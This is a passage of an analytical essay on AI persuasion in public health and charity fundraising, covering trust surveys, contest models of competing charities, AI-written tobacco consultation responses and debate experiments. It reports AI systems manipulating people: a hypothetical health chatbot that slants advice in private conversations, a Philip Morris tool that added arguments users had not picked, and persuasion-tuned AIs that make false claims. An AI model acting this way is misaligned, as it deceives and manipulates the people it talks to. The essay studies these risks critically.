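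The example assumes that people who distrust one campaign will also distrust others, and some evidence suggests that they do. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Of these, 265, or almost 35%, said that what scientists and politicians told them about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 91% of the 265 blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. The survey has no comparison group, and people who already disliked vaccines may have blamed the communication because it seemed a more respectable reason. The results support the claim that distrust spreads but can't be used to estimate how far.

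A chatbot could lengthen the time between gain and loss. Fauci said the same thing to everyone on television, so journalists could compare his words in March with his words in June. An agency's chatbot would slant its advice differently in thousands of private conversations, so it might take years for anyone to notice the pattern, and the campaign could benefit throughout. When someone published the chatbot's instructions, every parent who had used it would have reason to doubt the advice she got, and perhaps the chatbots of other health bodies.

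### How much of the fall in trust came from messaging

Americans trust their health agencies much less than they used to. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* reports a survey of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public-health charity.

| Americans who trust the health advice of | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
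|---|---|---|---|
| **The CDC** | 75% | about 50% | −25 points |
| **State health agencies** | 80% | 66% | −14 points |
| **Local health officials** | 82% | 70% | −12 points |

The share who considered childhood vaccines "very safe" also fell, from 70% in 2021–2022 to 57%, although the case for those vaccines had not weakened. Local officials lost trust even though they had not made the CDC's statements, as one would expect if trust is partly a shared resource. But they lost only about half as much as the CDC, so the body at the centre of a dispute seems to suffer more of the damage, which gives it some reason to be careful.

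Many people blame officials' messaging for public mistrust during the pandemic. A chapter heading in the *After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), from the Republican-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, attributes mistrust to officials "flip flopping" on masks. The panel also says that restrictions on freedom sowed distrust, faulty early CDC test kits undermined trust, and Democratic candidates may have fed early distrust of the vaccines. Even by the panel's account, messaging was one cause among several, and some of the others were policy failures that better wording would not have fixed.

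The dates also weaken the case for blaming the early messaging. Fauci's advice against masks and his herd-immunity remarks date from 2020, but 75% of Americans still trusted the CDC's advice in 2022, and most of the measured fall in trust came later. That fall could be a delayed effect of 2020, as more people heard about those cases from politicians and commentators who kept bringing them up. It could equally come from the arguments over vaccine mandates, the general split between the parties or, near the end of the period, Kennedy's campaign against the agency's own advice. A survey that asks how much people trust the CDC can't separate these causes.

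The experiments by Petersen and Böhm show that wording affects trust, but they can't show how much of a 25-point national fall in trust came from particular sentences in 2020, because everyone in the country lived through the same year and there is no comparison group. Messaging probably contributed, and the cases gave critics true stories to tell, but the size of its contribution is unknown and could be small.

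It is also uncertain how much a loss of trust changes what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes an experiment in which researchers raised some people's trust in science and lowered others', so that one group averaged 5.0 and the other 4.3. The groups did not differ detectably in their intentions to keep their distance or wash their hands. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the group with more trust was slightly less willing to wear masks (5.8 against 6.0) and to get vaccinated (4.9 against 5.3).

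If trust has little effect on behaviour, the example's estimate of 100 people lost per campaign is too high, and a slanted message may benefit even the health system as a whole. But one short experiment, which changed people's trust by less than a point and then measured their intentions, is weak evidence about someone who stops opening letters from the health service after years of disappointment. This uncertainty makes the slanted message more attractive to a campaign's director, who can count extra vaccinations within weeks but has no comparable figure for the loss of trust.

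## Charities competing for the same donors

Charities that ask the same people for money share a donation pool as well as those people's trust. The pool is the total that donors give to all the causes competing for their money. The directors of the hospice and the food bank would each be sorry to see the other charity close. But if the town's donors have a fixed amount to give, every extra pound the hospice raises is a pound less for the food bank or some other cause.

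### Why competition raises the cost of fundraising

Economists studied this kind of competition long before AI. Rose-Ackerman (1982), in *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising*, described a market in which people give only to charities that have sent them a brochure, and every brochure costs the same. A charity writes first to the people most likely to give, then works down its list until another batch would cost more than it brings in. Its manager ignores the gifts that the brochures take from other charities.

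When a new charity joins, donors receive more brochures and the average brochure attracts less money. Newcomers still join as long as they can cover their costs. If nothing stops them, the market ends up with many very small charities that spend almost everything they raise on fundraising. Rose-Ackerman compares this to a congested road, where drivers consider their own journey time but not the delay they cause others.

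Donors who prefer charities with low fundraising costs do not necessarily stop those costs from rising. In a second version of Rose-Ackerman's model, each charity tells donors what share of its income it spent on fundraising last year, and donors prefer a low share. A charity that spends much more than the others then loses gifts. But newcomers push up costs for every charity at once, so even the low-cost ones become more expensive. Costs stop rising early only if donors assume that any new charity must be wasteful, which keeps newcomers out.

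Real charities are far from the extreme case. American charities spend around 18% of contributions on fundraising, according to tax figures cited in *Fundraising and optimal policy rules* (Mungan and Yörük, 2009). Rose-Ackerman suggests that loyal donors and a limited supply of people willing to found charities hold the process back. Her model indicates which way competition pushes charities, but not how far.

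She also explains that someone who supports the hospice gains if its appeals persuade other people to give money they would have spent on themselves. That supporter should mind if the appeals only move gifts from the food bank, which he likes just as much, because he gains almost nothing and the cost of the appeals comes out of the total donated.

### What happens when asking becomes cheap

AI lowers the cost of each appeal, but in Mungan and Yörük's model, cheaper appeals can lead charities to spend more on fundraising in total. A donor has a fixed sum to give, say £20, and gives it to whichever of the charities that ask her seems closest to her own views. If none ask, she gives nothing.

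If a donor can't tell which of two charities suits her better and both ask, each has an even chance of getting her £20, so asking is worth £10 to each on average. If an appeal costs £12, a second appeal would lose money, so only one charity asks. At £8, both ask, and together they spend £16 to raise a gift that either could have raised alone for £8. Mungan and Yörük show that fundraising becomes excessive in this way whenever an appeal costs less than half the gift.

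With more charities, appeals at £4 each allow up to five to ask the same donor before the next one would lose money, and appeals at 10p allow up to two hundred. In each case the charities may spend the whole £20 between them. Cheap appeals would save money if there were only two charities, since two appeals at 10p cost 20p, but with many charities the saving is spent on more appeals.

In the model, the donor never gives more than £20, however many charities write to her. If the extra appeals persuaded her to give more, some of them would be worth sending.

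### A contest for £1 million

A small model of the hospice and the food bank can show how AI affects each charity's income. Suppose the town's donors give the two charities a total of £1 million a year, whatever either charity does. Each charity chooses how much to spend on fundraising, and its share of the gifts is its effective effort divided by the two charities' total effective effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest. Muñoz-Sobrado (2023) points out in *Competing for Donations* that an earlier model of competing charities, by Aldashev and Verdier, closely resembles one.

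Without AI, a pound of spending counts as a pound of effective effort. If the hospice spends *h* and the food bank spends *f*, the hospice has this much left after paying for its fundraising:

1,000,000 × *h*/(*h* + *f*) − *h*.

An extra pound of spending brings the hospice 1,000,000 × *f*/(*h* + *f*)² in gifts, so it keeps spending until that amount falls to £1. The same is true for the food bank, with *h* and *f* swapped. Both conditions hold only if the two charities spend the same amount, and setting *f* = *h* gives 1,000,000/(4*h*) = 1. Each therefore spends £250,000, receives £500,000 and nets £250,000.

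If only the hospice uses AI, and this makes each pound it spends three times as effective, its share becomes 3*h*/(3*h* + *f*). An extra pound now brings in 1,000,000 × 3*f*/(3*h* + *f*)² for the hospice and 1,000,000 × 3*h*/(3*h* + *f*)² for the food bank. Both amounts equal £1 when the charities again spend the same, this time £187,500 each. The hospice gets three-quarters of the gifts and nets £562,500, while the food bank gets a quarter and nets £62,500.

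If both charities use AI, the factors of three cancel. Each charity spends £250,000, receives half the gifts and nets £250,000, as it did before either had the AI.

So far the AI's only harm to the two charities has been its price. Suppose also that each charity that adopts it costs both of them £50,000 a year, because some donors grow wary of every friendly message and cancel regular gifts.

| | Each spends | Hospice nets | Food bank nets | Hospice nets, less lost trust | Food bank nets, less lost trust |
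|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither uses AI** | £250,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 |
| **Only the hospice does** | £187,500 | £562,500 | £62,500 | £512,500 | £12,500 |
| **Both do** | £250,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 | £150,000 | £150,000 |

When the cost of lost trust is included, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each charity does better with the AI whatever the other does, so both use it and end up with £150,000 instead of the £250,000 they could have had if neither did.

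A charity that holds back alone also looks worse to donors. When only the hospice uses the AI, it spends 25p of every pound it receives on fundraising, while the food bank spends 75p. A donor who checks fundraising costs before giving would choose the hospice. Donors in Rose-Ackerman's model choose this way, so a charity that loses gifts keeps losing them, because its costs take up a growing share of what is left.

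### How much the pool would have to grow

Both charities would gain from using the AI if it brought in enough new money. In this contest each charity nets a quarter of the pool, because together they spend half of it competing. When both use the AI, each also loses £100,000 in trust. Each netted £250,000 before, so a quarter of the pool must now exceed £350,000 for them to be better off. The pool must therefore grow by more than 40%, to over £1.4 million.

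The two charities lose £200,000 in trust between them but need £400,000 in new gifts to make up for it, because they would spend half of the new money competing for it. Muñoz-Sobrado reaches a related conclusion from American data. In his model, charities already advertise too much, and the waste grows as more money becomes available. He argues that tax deductions for giving should be about ten cents in the dollar smaller than economists' estimates that ignore this effect, though he warns that the figure is sensitive to his assumptions.

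The factor of 3 and the £50,000 are illustrative. The AI in the Save the Children experiment did raise about three times as much as the canvassers, but from people the researchers were paying to take part. Nobody has measured how much trust a charity loses when another charity uses AI.

The dilemma holds for a range of numbers. With the same trust cost, it appears once AI makes a pound of fundraising about 1.24 times as effective. If the factor stays at 3, it holds for any trust cost up to £187,500.

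The contest also makes charities compete much harder than they really do. In it, they spend half of all gifts on fundraising, compared with about 18% in the American figures. If each charity's effective effort is raised to the power 0.36 before the shares are worked out, extra effort brings smaller and smaller returns, and the two charities spend 18% of the gifts between them. Each then nets £410,000 if neither uses the AI and £310,000 if both do. If only the hospice uses it, the hospice nets about £461,000 and the food bank about £266,000. The charities still face a prisoner's dilemma, but less is at stake, and the pool would have to grow by only about 24% for both to gain from using the AI.

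### New gifts or moved gifts

Whether the charities are caught in an arms race therefore depends on how much of the money their appeals raise is new rather than diverted from other charities. The evidence from matching grants, disaster appeals, letters and online advertisements is mixed, and nearly all of it is about fundraising without AI.

*Does fundraising create new giving?* (Meer, 2017) reports the most encouraging result. On DonorsChoose, an American website, teachers post requests for classroom supplies and the public pays for them. Sponsors offered matching grants, which add to each gift, for requests with certain features, such as a particular subject or school. Meer found that the grants raised giving to those requests without reducing giving to similar ones, either at the time or later. But the data covered only that website, so if a donor gave $50 more to a classroom and $50 less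 to a hospice, the hospice's loss would not appear.

In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) used fuller records of each donor's giving, from accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation, a British organisation that passes on money to many charities. They studied donations around major disaster appeals. Gifts to the appeal rose and did not fall below normal afterwards, so the appeal increased giving. Other charities also received more at first but less later, and their total over the whole period was about the same because donors had given sooner rather than given more.

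In an interview with the American Economic Association (2022), Smith advised charities to keep fundraising after an appeal so that the money doesn't disappear. This is good advice for one charity, but if every charity follows it, donors get more appeals throughout the year. A disaster is also an unusual reason to give, because an earthquake creates a need that did not exist the week before, whereas a hospice's AI will mostly describe a need its donors already know about.

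Results for letters are similar. Merel van Diepen, Bas Donkers and Philip Hans Franses (2009), in *Dynamic and Competitive Effects of Direct Mailings*, studied households that received letters from several large Dutch charities. One charity's letters tended to raise households' total giving to these charities, perhaps by reminding people to give, but the effect soon faded.

Adena and Hager (2024), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, found more evidence of diversion. They randomly assigned 7,686 German postal codes to a two-week Facebook campaign of Save the Children videos or to no campaign. They counted the charity's gifts from each area through every channel, whether or not the donor had clicked, and unlike most studies they also had data on gifts to other charities. During the campaign and the five weeks after it, the areas shown the videos gave Save the Children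 €17.65 more per million inhabitants per day, about 14% above the €129.30 in the other areas. But similar charities received less than they would have without the campaign.

Save the Children raised €1.45 for every euro it spent on the advertisements, a profit of 45 cents. If more than 45 cents of that €1.45, or about 31%, came out of other charities' income, charities as a whole lost money on the campaign. Adena and Hager expect some new donors to give again, which would raise the return to €2.53 and the break-even share to about 60%. A campaign can therefore make money for one charity while charities as a whole gain almost nothing or lose money, and the charity can't tell from its own accounts whether this has happened.

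Gayle and Harrison (2026), in *Competition and Nonprofit's Strategic Responses*, estimate how much of the extra money a charity raises by spending more on fundraising comes from other charities. They used 1989–2003 tax returns from 47,889 American charities in seven sectors, such as education, health and the environment, to model how donors in each local area choose where to give. They estimate that 73% to 81% of the extra money comes from outside the charities they studied, 13% to 16% from charities in the same sector, and 5% to 13% from charities in other sectors.

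If the same shares applied to the German campaign, other charities would have lost the equivalent of 19% to 27% of the €1.45. Charities as a whole would have gained 6 to 17 cents for each euro spent, compared with the 45 cents that Save the Children gained.

Those shares are probably optimistic. The money that Gayle and Harrison count as coming from outside includes gifts that would have gone to churches and other religious bodies, which file few returns, so some of it was diverted too. Their figures are also averages for all kinds of fundraising. Diversion could be much greater between two charities that write to the same ten thousand people, and smaller where AI reaches people no charity had contacted in years.

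The only evidence involving AI comes from the petition experiments. It suggests diversion, since part of what the sponsors gained would otherwise have gone to other good causes. But the researchers had supplied that money, and the experiments don't show whether the conversations changed what people gave of their own money.

None of this suggests that the pool would grow by 40%. Gayle and Harrison note that Americans have given around 2% of national income for decades, even as the number of charities rose quickly and each charity spent more on fundraising. Growth of 40% would raise that share to 2.8%. That stability makes a large jump seem unlikely, though it doesn't prove that fundraising achieves nothing, since giving might have fallen without it.

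Combined donations to the hospice and the food bank could still grow by 40% even if total giving stayed the same, because their AIs might win gifts that would have gone to the animal shelter or the museum. Both directors would see donations rise and conclude that AI had created new giving, while the shelter's director would see donations fall.

### Why fundraising may not escalate

Gayle and Harrison found that charities' fundraising efforts are mostly strategic substitutes, meaning that when one charity does more, its rivals want to do less. An arms race in spending requires strategic complements, where one charity's increase makes its rivals want to spend more, which leads the first to raise its spending again.

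One charity's appeal could make donors more aware of a need, so that the next appeal works better and its sender has reason to send more. Or it could make donors tired of being asked, so that the next appeal works less well and its sender cuts back. Gayle and Harrison estimated that a rival's appeals made a charity's own appeals less effective in more than 99% of pairs of charities in the same sector and in all pairs in different sectors.

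On average, a 10% rise in one rival's spending lowered a charity's effectiveness by 11.3% if the rival was in the same sector and by 2.27% if it was in another. The 11.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that one charity's fundraising only slightly reduces another's share of gifts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The researchers again found that charities were substitutes when they repeated the analysis with returns from 2011 to 2019, but they are cautious about the newer figures because the tax form changed.

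They also used the model to estimate what would happen if one charity in each area disappeared. With one education charity gone, the remaining education charities would spend about 13% more on average, because their appeals would become more productive. Conversely, a new competitor would lead most charities to cut their own spending a little, but total spending would still rise because the newcomer would spend more than the others cut.

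If charities respond to AI in the same way, the food bank would react to the hospice's new campaign by sending fewer letters, because its letters would bring in less. In the £1 million contest, too, the food bank cuts its spending from £250,000 to £187,500 when only the hospice has the AI. Competition doesn't seem to push well-meaning charities to spend ever more, at least not the average American charity in these years.

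But how much to spend and whether to use AI are different decisions. In the contest, the food bank cuts its budget if it can't use the AI, and still gains by adopting the AI if it can. Gayle and Harrison measured spending rather than fundraising methods, and a charity that replaced its printed letters with an AI could report lower fundraising costs while contacting its donors ten times as often. Their finding is good evidence against runaway budgets, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will spread.

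AI might spread less completely than the simple dilemma implies. After the loss of trust, the first charity to adopt AI gains £262,500 and the second only £137,500, because the donors the second reaches have already heard from the first. If the AI cost £200,000 a year to run, the hospice would buy it and the food bank would not. Each director would have a reason to move first, because the charity that moved second would be left with £12,500. At any price below £137,500, both would buy it.

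Fundraising can also be wasteful without escalating. *Do Nonprofits Engage in Excessive Fundraising?* (Gayle, 2024) used a similar model to estimate how much American charities would spend if someone set their budgets to benefit charities and donors together. Between 2008 and 2018, actual spending in local markets averaged 29% above that level. Gayle attributes the excess mainly to "donor-stealing", in which one charity's appeals take gifts from another, and says this outweighs what donors gain from learning about causes they like. Gayle and Harrison found that, in the earlier period, charities spent 23% more than they would have if those in the same sector had set their budgets jointly. This does not show that charities could keep to such an agreement.

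### Irritation

The dilemma in the contest depends on the £50,000 that each adopter costs both charities. Irritated donors are the most obvious source of such a loss. In *Does Irritation Induced by Charitable Direct Mailings Reduce Donations?* (2009), van Diepen, Donkers and Franses combined a survey with a field experiment on letters from large Dutch charities. The letters irritated people, but the irritation changed neither what they said they would give nor what they gave.

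Donors may react differently to AI than to letters. A household can throw away a letter unread, and charities can afford to send only a limited number. An AI can write every week, answer replies and bring up what the donor told it last month. A donor who learns that a warm exchange about her late husband was with a machine may feel something stronger than irritation. Still, the best guess from the letters is that people will tolerate a lot before they stop giving, and that the cost of lost trust may be well below £50,000.

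If it were zero, both charities would use the AI and each would net £250,000, as in the earlier version of the contest. Their only reason to regret adopting the AI would be its price. But ten thousand people would receive far more requests while giving the same total.

### What it costs to be asked

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), the economists Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier tried to put a monetary value on being asked for donations. They sent fundraisers door to door in towns around Chicago, some collecting for a local children's hospital and others for a research centre in North Carolina. Some households received a doorknob flyer beforehand telling them when the fundraiser would visit.

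A flyer announcing a fundraiser's visit reduced the share of households that opened the door by between 9% and 25%, although people who enjoy giving would have made sure to be at home. When the flyer also included a box that people could tick to ask not to be disturbed, giving fell by between 28% and 42%. Most of the lost gifts were under $10. It seems that many small donors had been giving mainly because refusing someone on the doorstep is unpleasant.

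Using these results and a related experiment, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier estimated that refusing a fundraiser was as unpleasant as losing $3.80 if the money was for the local hospital and $1.40 if it was for the distant centre. The households visited ended up worse off on average, even after counting the pleasure some people took in giving. This finding points to a weakness in estimates like Gayle's, which infer from people's gifts that fundraising benefits them. In such a model, someone who gives £5 to make a fundraiser go away is counted as a satisfied donor. If many people give for this reason, fundraising is more excessive than the 29% suggests.

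Ignoring a text message is much easier than closing a door on somebody, so each message from an AI should cost its recipient far less than $1.40, but the number of messages could make up for that. Suppose each one costs its recipient 5p worth of bother. If the hospice's AI writes once a week to all ten thousand people on its list, together they lose £26,000 a year, and as much again if the food bank does the same. The 5p is a guess, because nobody has measured what it costs to be asked by an AI. A conversation could cost more than a single message, since a donor who has exchanged six friendly replies may find it nearly as hard to refuse as she would on her doorstep.

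These people are not a party to the contest, and most of them give nothing in a typical year, so they can't punish a charity by withdrawing their support. Even if AI enlarged the pool by more than 40%, and both directors could show their trustees that everyone had gained, some of the new money would come from people who gave because it was easier than saying no.

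## Causes on opposite sides of a question

In October 2026, news outlets reported that bots had flooded a British government consultation with objections to a ban on disposable vapes. The headline on Sarwar's *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (2026) was typical. A health charity reading it might have decided that its opponents were already using AI and that it had to do the same.

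Causes on opposite sides of a question want each other to fail, unlike the hospice and the food bank, which compete for donations but are each sorry when the other does badly. Opposing causes usually defend a questionable method by saying that the other side already uses it, and the vape case shows how hard that claim can be to check.

### What the bots did

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath wrote the study behind the headlines, a short report in *Tobacco Control*. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), they used the government's published reports and a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask British public bodies for records. They did not look for bots themselves.

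The consultation ran for eight weeks from October 2023 and drew 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care judged that bots had sent 90,835 of them, or 76%. Its reasons, given in *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), were that the data did not fit the route people take when they fill in the form by hand, and that many identical responses arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses.

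Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives details the department released to Maani and Gilmore. All but two of the bot responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. None contained a written comment, although the form had 27 boxes for them. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have seemed to oppose restrictions, whereas 79.6% of the responses it kept supported them.

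Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's judgement. It refused their first request because of the cost, and refused a narrower one under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released the content of the responses, but not the technical data that would show where they came from. The researchers wrote that they could not attribute "source, intent or commercial sponsorship". They thought the scale and uniformity suggested a coordinated campaign, and noted that tobacco companies had previously tried to influence consultations with mass submissions.

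They did not say that the bots used AI either. That description came from The Guardian. The bots wrote nothing, and a short script could tick the same three boxes ninety thousand times, so the task did not need a language model. Whoever ran the bots was also trying to make an opinion look popular, which is different from persuading the public of it. The department removed the bots' responses, and the ban went ahead. The case is good evidence that somebody tried to rig a consultation in 2023, but poor evidence that opponents of the ban were using AI persuasion in 2026.

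### A campaign that journalists could trace

A stronger case is the European Commission's 2026 consultation on tobacco rules, which received about 88,000 contributions in a month. Similar consultations usually get fewer than 1,000. Journalists at two Dutch broadcasters, Pointer and NOS, analysed more than 65,000 of the contributions and concluded that AI had written 22,500 in full. Nearly all of those came from one tool built by the tobacco company Philip Morris International, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). The committee campaigns against the company, but the figures come from the journalists.

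The tool worked in a few steps:

1. A poster in a tobacconist's shop, an email or an advertisement sent a customer to a site called "Your Voice Your Choice", which mentioned Philip Morris only in small print.
2. The customer said whether they smoked and what they used.
3. They picked the points that mattered to them from a list of eleven. Only one of the eleven favoured stricter rules.
4. The AI wrote a response in the first person, ready to submit.

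In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the customer had not picked. The effect was largest in countries where the campaign was most active. AI had written nearly three-quarters of the Dutch submissions, as NL Times reported in *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company’s* (2026), and most of those came from the company's tool.

Philip Morris replied that it was helping people to take part. *Due testate olandesi accusano Philip Morris di aver 'truccato' con l'IA* (Torbidoni, 2026) quotes the company's view that anti-tobacco lobbyists wanted to discredit opinions that challenged their own account. The defence is partly fair, because the people who submitted these responses were real, unlike the vape bots, and many probably did oppose stricter rules. But the company had chosen most of their reasons for them, much as the selective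 vaccine chatbot chooses a mother's reasons for her.

Health groups responded without using AI of their own. Doctors and health charities in the Netherlands planned a complaint to the advertising regulator (NL Times, *Dutch doctors file complaint against Philip Morris over misleading ad campaign*, 2026). In Britain, the charity Action on Smoking and Health asked its allies to sign a form letter to the government. Bates (2026), in *Think carefully before you sign this letter*, called the letter political cheerleading. He supports vaping as a way to stop smoking and thinks the restrictions will harm smokers.

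The two sides also disagree about whose comments are genuine. After 18,480 people and organisations responded to an earlier European consultation on nicotine taxes, campaigners complained that pro-industry comments had swamped it. The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders* replied that most of the comments came from ordinary consumers who opposed the tax. Accusations like these let each side sincerely believe that it is only responding to the other.

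### Richardson's arms race

Between the world wars, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, described arms races in which each country believes it is only responding. His equations also fit two opposed campaigns. Let *x* be one campaign's effort and *y* its rival's. The first campaign's effort changes at the rate

*ky* − *ax* + *g*,

and the rival's changes at the rate *kx* − *ay* + *g*.

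Here *k* is how strongly a campaign reacts to its rival's effort. The drag *a* is how strongly fatigue and cost reduce its own effort. The grievance *g* is the campaign's motivation to act even if the rival did nothing.

The campaigns are equal, so they settle at the same level, where neither effort is changing. Setting *y* = *x* and the rate of change to zero gives *kx* − *ax* + *g* = 0, and therefore

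*x* = *g*/(*a* − *k*).

This level exists only if *k* is smaller than *a*. If *k* reaches *a*, effort grows without limit. With *a* = 1, the results are:

| Reaction to the rival (*k*) | Level at which each side settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | *g* |
| 0.6 | 2.5*g* |
| 0.9 | 10*g* |
| 1 | No ceiling |

Effort rises so steeply with *k* because each campaign's response prompts another from its rival. At *k* = 0.6, a campaign makes an effort of *g* for its own reasons, adds 0.6*g* because its rival did the same, then adds 0.36*g* because the rival added 0.6*g*, and so on, for a total of 2.5*g*. At *k* = 0.9, each response is nearly as large as the last, and the total is 10*g*. At *k* = 1, the responses never shrink, so the total grows without limit.

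AI makes each extra conversation cheaper, which lowers *a*. Suppose the campaigns react as before, with *k* = 0.6, but *a* falls from 1 to 0.7. Each side's effort then settles at *g*/0.1, or 10*g*, four times its earlier level, although neither side has become angrier or more easily provoked. If *a* falls to 0.6, effort grows without limit. The price per conversation can fall much further than that, but *a* also includes the weariness of staff and supporters, which AI does not remove.

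The equations also weaken one reason for moving first. Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap between the campaigns shrinks at the rate (*a* + *k*) times its size. If time is in years, *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.6, only about a fifth of a head start remains after one year, while effort stays higher on both sides.

The forecast is unreliable because persuasion, unlike a missile, depends on the target's attention. An AI can persuade only people who reply to it, and NextGen America's texts drew replies from about one person in seventeen. The model has no ceiling only because Richardson kept *a* fixed. As both campaigns send more messages, people will probably ignore more of them, so the drag should rise again and effort should level off somewhere.

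A campaign may also react to its rival by doing less. Gayle and Harrison found that American charities in the same field mostly cut back when a rival spent more, which would make *k* negative. At *k* = −0.5, each side would settle at two-thirds of *g*. But those charities compete for gifts, and nobody has measured *k* for causes that want to defeat each other. Opposed causes probably escalate more often, because a campaign against a ban has more reason to answer the campaign for it than a hospice has to answer a food bank.

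Richardson tested his equations on the arms budgets of the two European alliances from 1909 to 1913 and found a close fit, but he had only four yearly changes to test them on. He said the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

The largest difference from an arms race is that when two campaigns double their arguments, the people listening may end up knowing more, whereas two countries that double their arsenals are poorer and no safer.

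### When rivalry informs people

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica model persuaders who choose what information to produce for an audience that then decides what to do. They find that rivals reveal at least as much as they would if they cooperated, whatever each of them wants, provided that every persuader can add any further information to what the others have revealed. Without that condition, rivalry can leave the audience less well informed than cooperation would.

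Suppose a council will ban disposable vapes if it thinks the ban has at least a 50% chance of working. It initially puts the chance at 30%. A health charity that wants the ban commissions a study and must publish the result. The charity can't invent the result, but it can choose the study's design. It picks one that always gives a positive result if the ban would work, and gives a positive result three times in seven if it would not.

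Imagine a hundred councils in this position. The ban would work in 30 of them and fail in the other 70. The study reports success in all 30 where it would work, but also in 30 where it would fail. The councils know the study's design, so they take a report of success to mean that the ban has a 50% chance of working, which is just enough to persuade them. Sixty councils ban vapes, and the ban fails in half of them.

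An association of vape shops now commissions its own study. If that study separates the real successes from the false ones, the number of bans falls from 60 to 30, which the shops prefer. They might prefer a slanted study that stops even more bans, but the charity could respond with its own study separating the two. Either side can guarantee 30 bans by having everything published, so neither has to accept a worse result. The councils end up fully informed, though neither side set out to inform them.

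Most of the conditions that make this work are missing when people talk to an AI. The councils can rely on the studies because nobody can fake a result, but an AI told to persuade makes false claims, and makes more of them when its operator tunes it to be more persuasive. The people talking to it mostly fail to notice. The councils also know how each study was designed and allow for it, while someone talking to a chatbot usually doesn't know its instructions.

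The most serious problem is that each side makes its case in private. A council reads both studies, but a voter may have a long conversation with one campaign's AI and none with the other's. The vape shops can read the charity's leaflet and correct it, but they can't do that with ten thousand private conversations that each use different arguments, even if they have the information the voters are missing.

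Campaigns also have a reason to keep their audiences separate. In the petition experiments, AI got people to act mainly when they already agreed, so a campaign that wants signatures will write to its own supporters first. Suppose half a town rates a ban at 60 out of 100, the other half rates it at 40, and a conversation with an AI moves people ten points toward the side it argues for. If each campaign reaches only its own supporters, the two halves move to 70 and 30, and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 40.

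| Who talks to whom | First half | Second half | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody talks to anyone** | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| **Both AIs talk to everyone** | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| **Each AI talks to its own side** | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

In the middle row the campaigns cancel out, but people have at least heard both cases. In the last row the average is the same, but the town is more divided. A poll that reported only the average would show no difference between the three rows.

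*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was new, predicts a further step, in which people who fear manipulation by the other side's AI keep themselves and their children away from anything that doesn't match their ideology, until the groups can hardly cooperate. The essay presents this as an extreme scenario. The prediction also concerns AI far more persuasive than the systems in the experiments, whose effects mostly faded within months.

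### Experiments with both sides in the room

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested what happens when people hear both sides of a question. Human judges answered questions about a story they had not read. Two AIs argued for different answers and could quote from the story. The judges could see which quotations were genuine. Judges who read the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. When the researchers made the AIs more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

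That is close to what Gentzkow and Kamenica's model predicts, and the set-up met the model's conditions unusually well. Neither AI could pass off a fake quotation, both addressed the same person, and each could answer the other. The questions also had right answers, and the judges had no stake in the answers.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues studied a harder subject, claims about Covid-19 on which people already held strong views. People who heard two AIs argue opposite sides judged the claims about 10% more accurately than people who consulted a single AI. Sceptics gained too, though less than people with mainstream beliefs.

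Optimised AI persuasion can leave people better informed if they hear both sides together, but a campaign has little reason to arrange this. The charity that wants a ban gains nothing by inviting the vape shops' AI into its conversations. The experiments worked because researchers brought the two sides together and paid people to listen. A consultation or a public broadcaster could also bring the sides together, but neither has tested this with real campaigns.

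### Methods that favour the true side

Scott Alexander's 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* divides methods of winning a dispute into symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone, and asymmetric weapons, which work better for the side that is right. Violence is symmetric, and so are slick videos and emotional stories, since a side that is wrong can pay for a good film-maker as easily as one that is right. His examples of asymmetric weapons are reasoned debate and careful experiments, which are slow and often fail but on average push towards the truth.

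He concluded that a cause relying on symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence". It may have more money or talent than its opponents this year and less next year, and being right gives it no advantage. A cause that believes it is right should therefore prefer asymmetric methods, even when a symmetric one would win faster.

AI persuasion can work about equally well for both sides of a question or favor the side with better facts, as the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues shows. Without a rule about accuracy, GPT-4o was only one point better at weakening belief in the theories, most of which were false, than at strengthening it. With the rule, that advantage grew to 6.4 points. The rule helps the side with better facts, so the other side has less reason to adopt it.

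Without any such limit, AI may take away advantages that well-meaning causes now have. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that American universities, news organisations and creative professions employ mostly left-leaning, cosmopolitan people, which has left populist movements short of skilled writers. AI could make up the shortage. Vaccination campaigns can call on most doctors and science journalists, but their opponents could close much of the gap by paying for AI software. Whether this is good or bad depends on which side is right, and a shortage of writers is poor evidence that a side is wrong.

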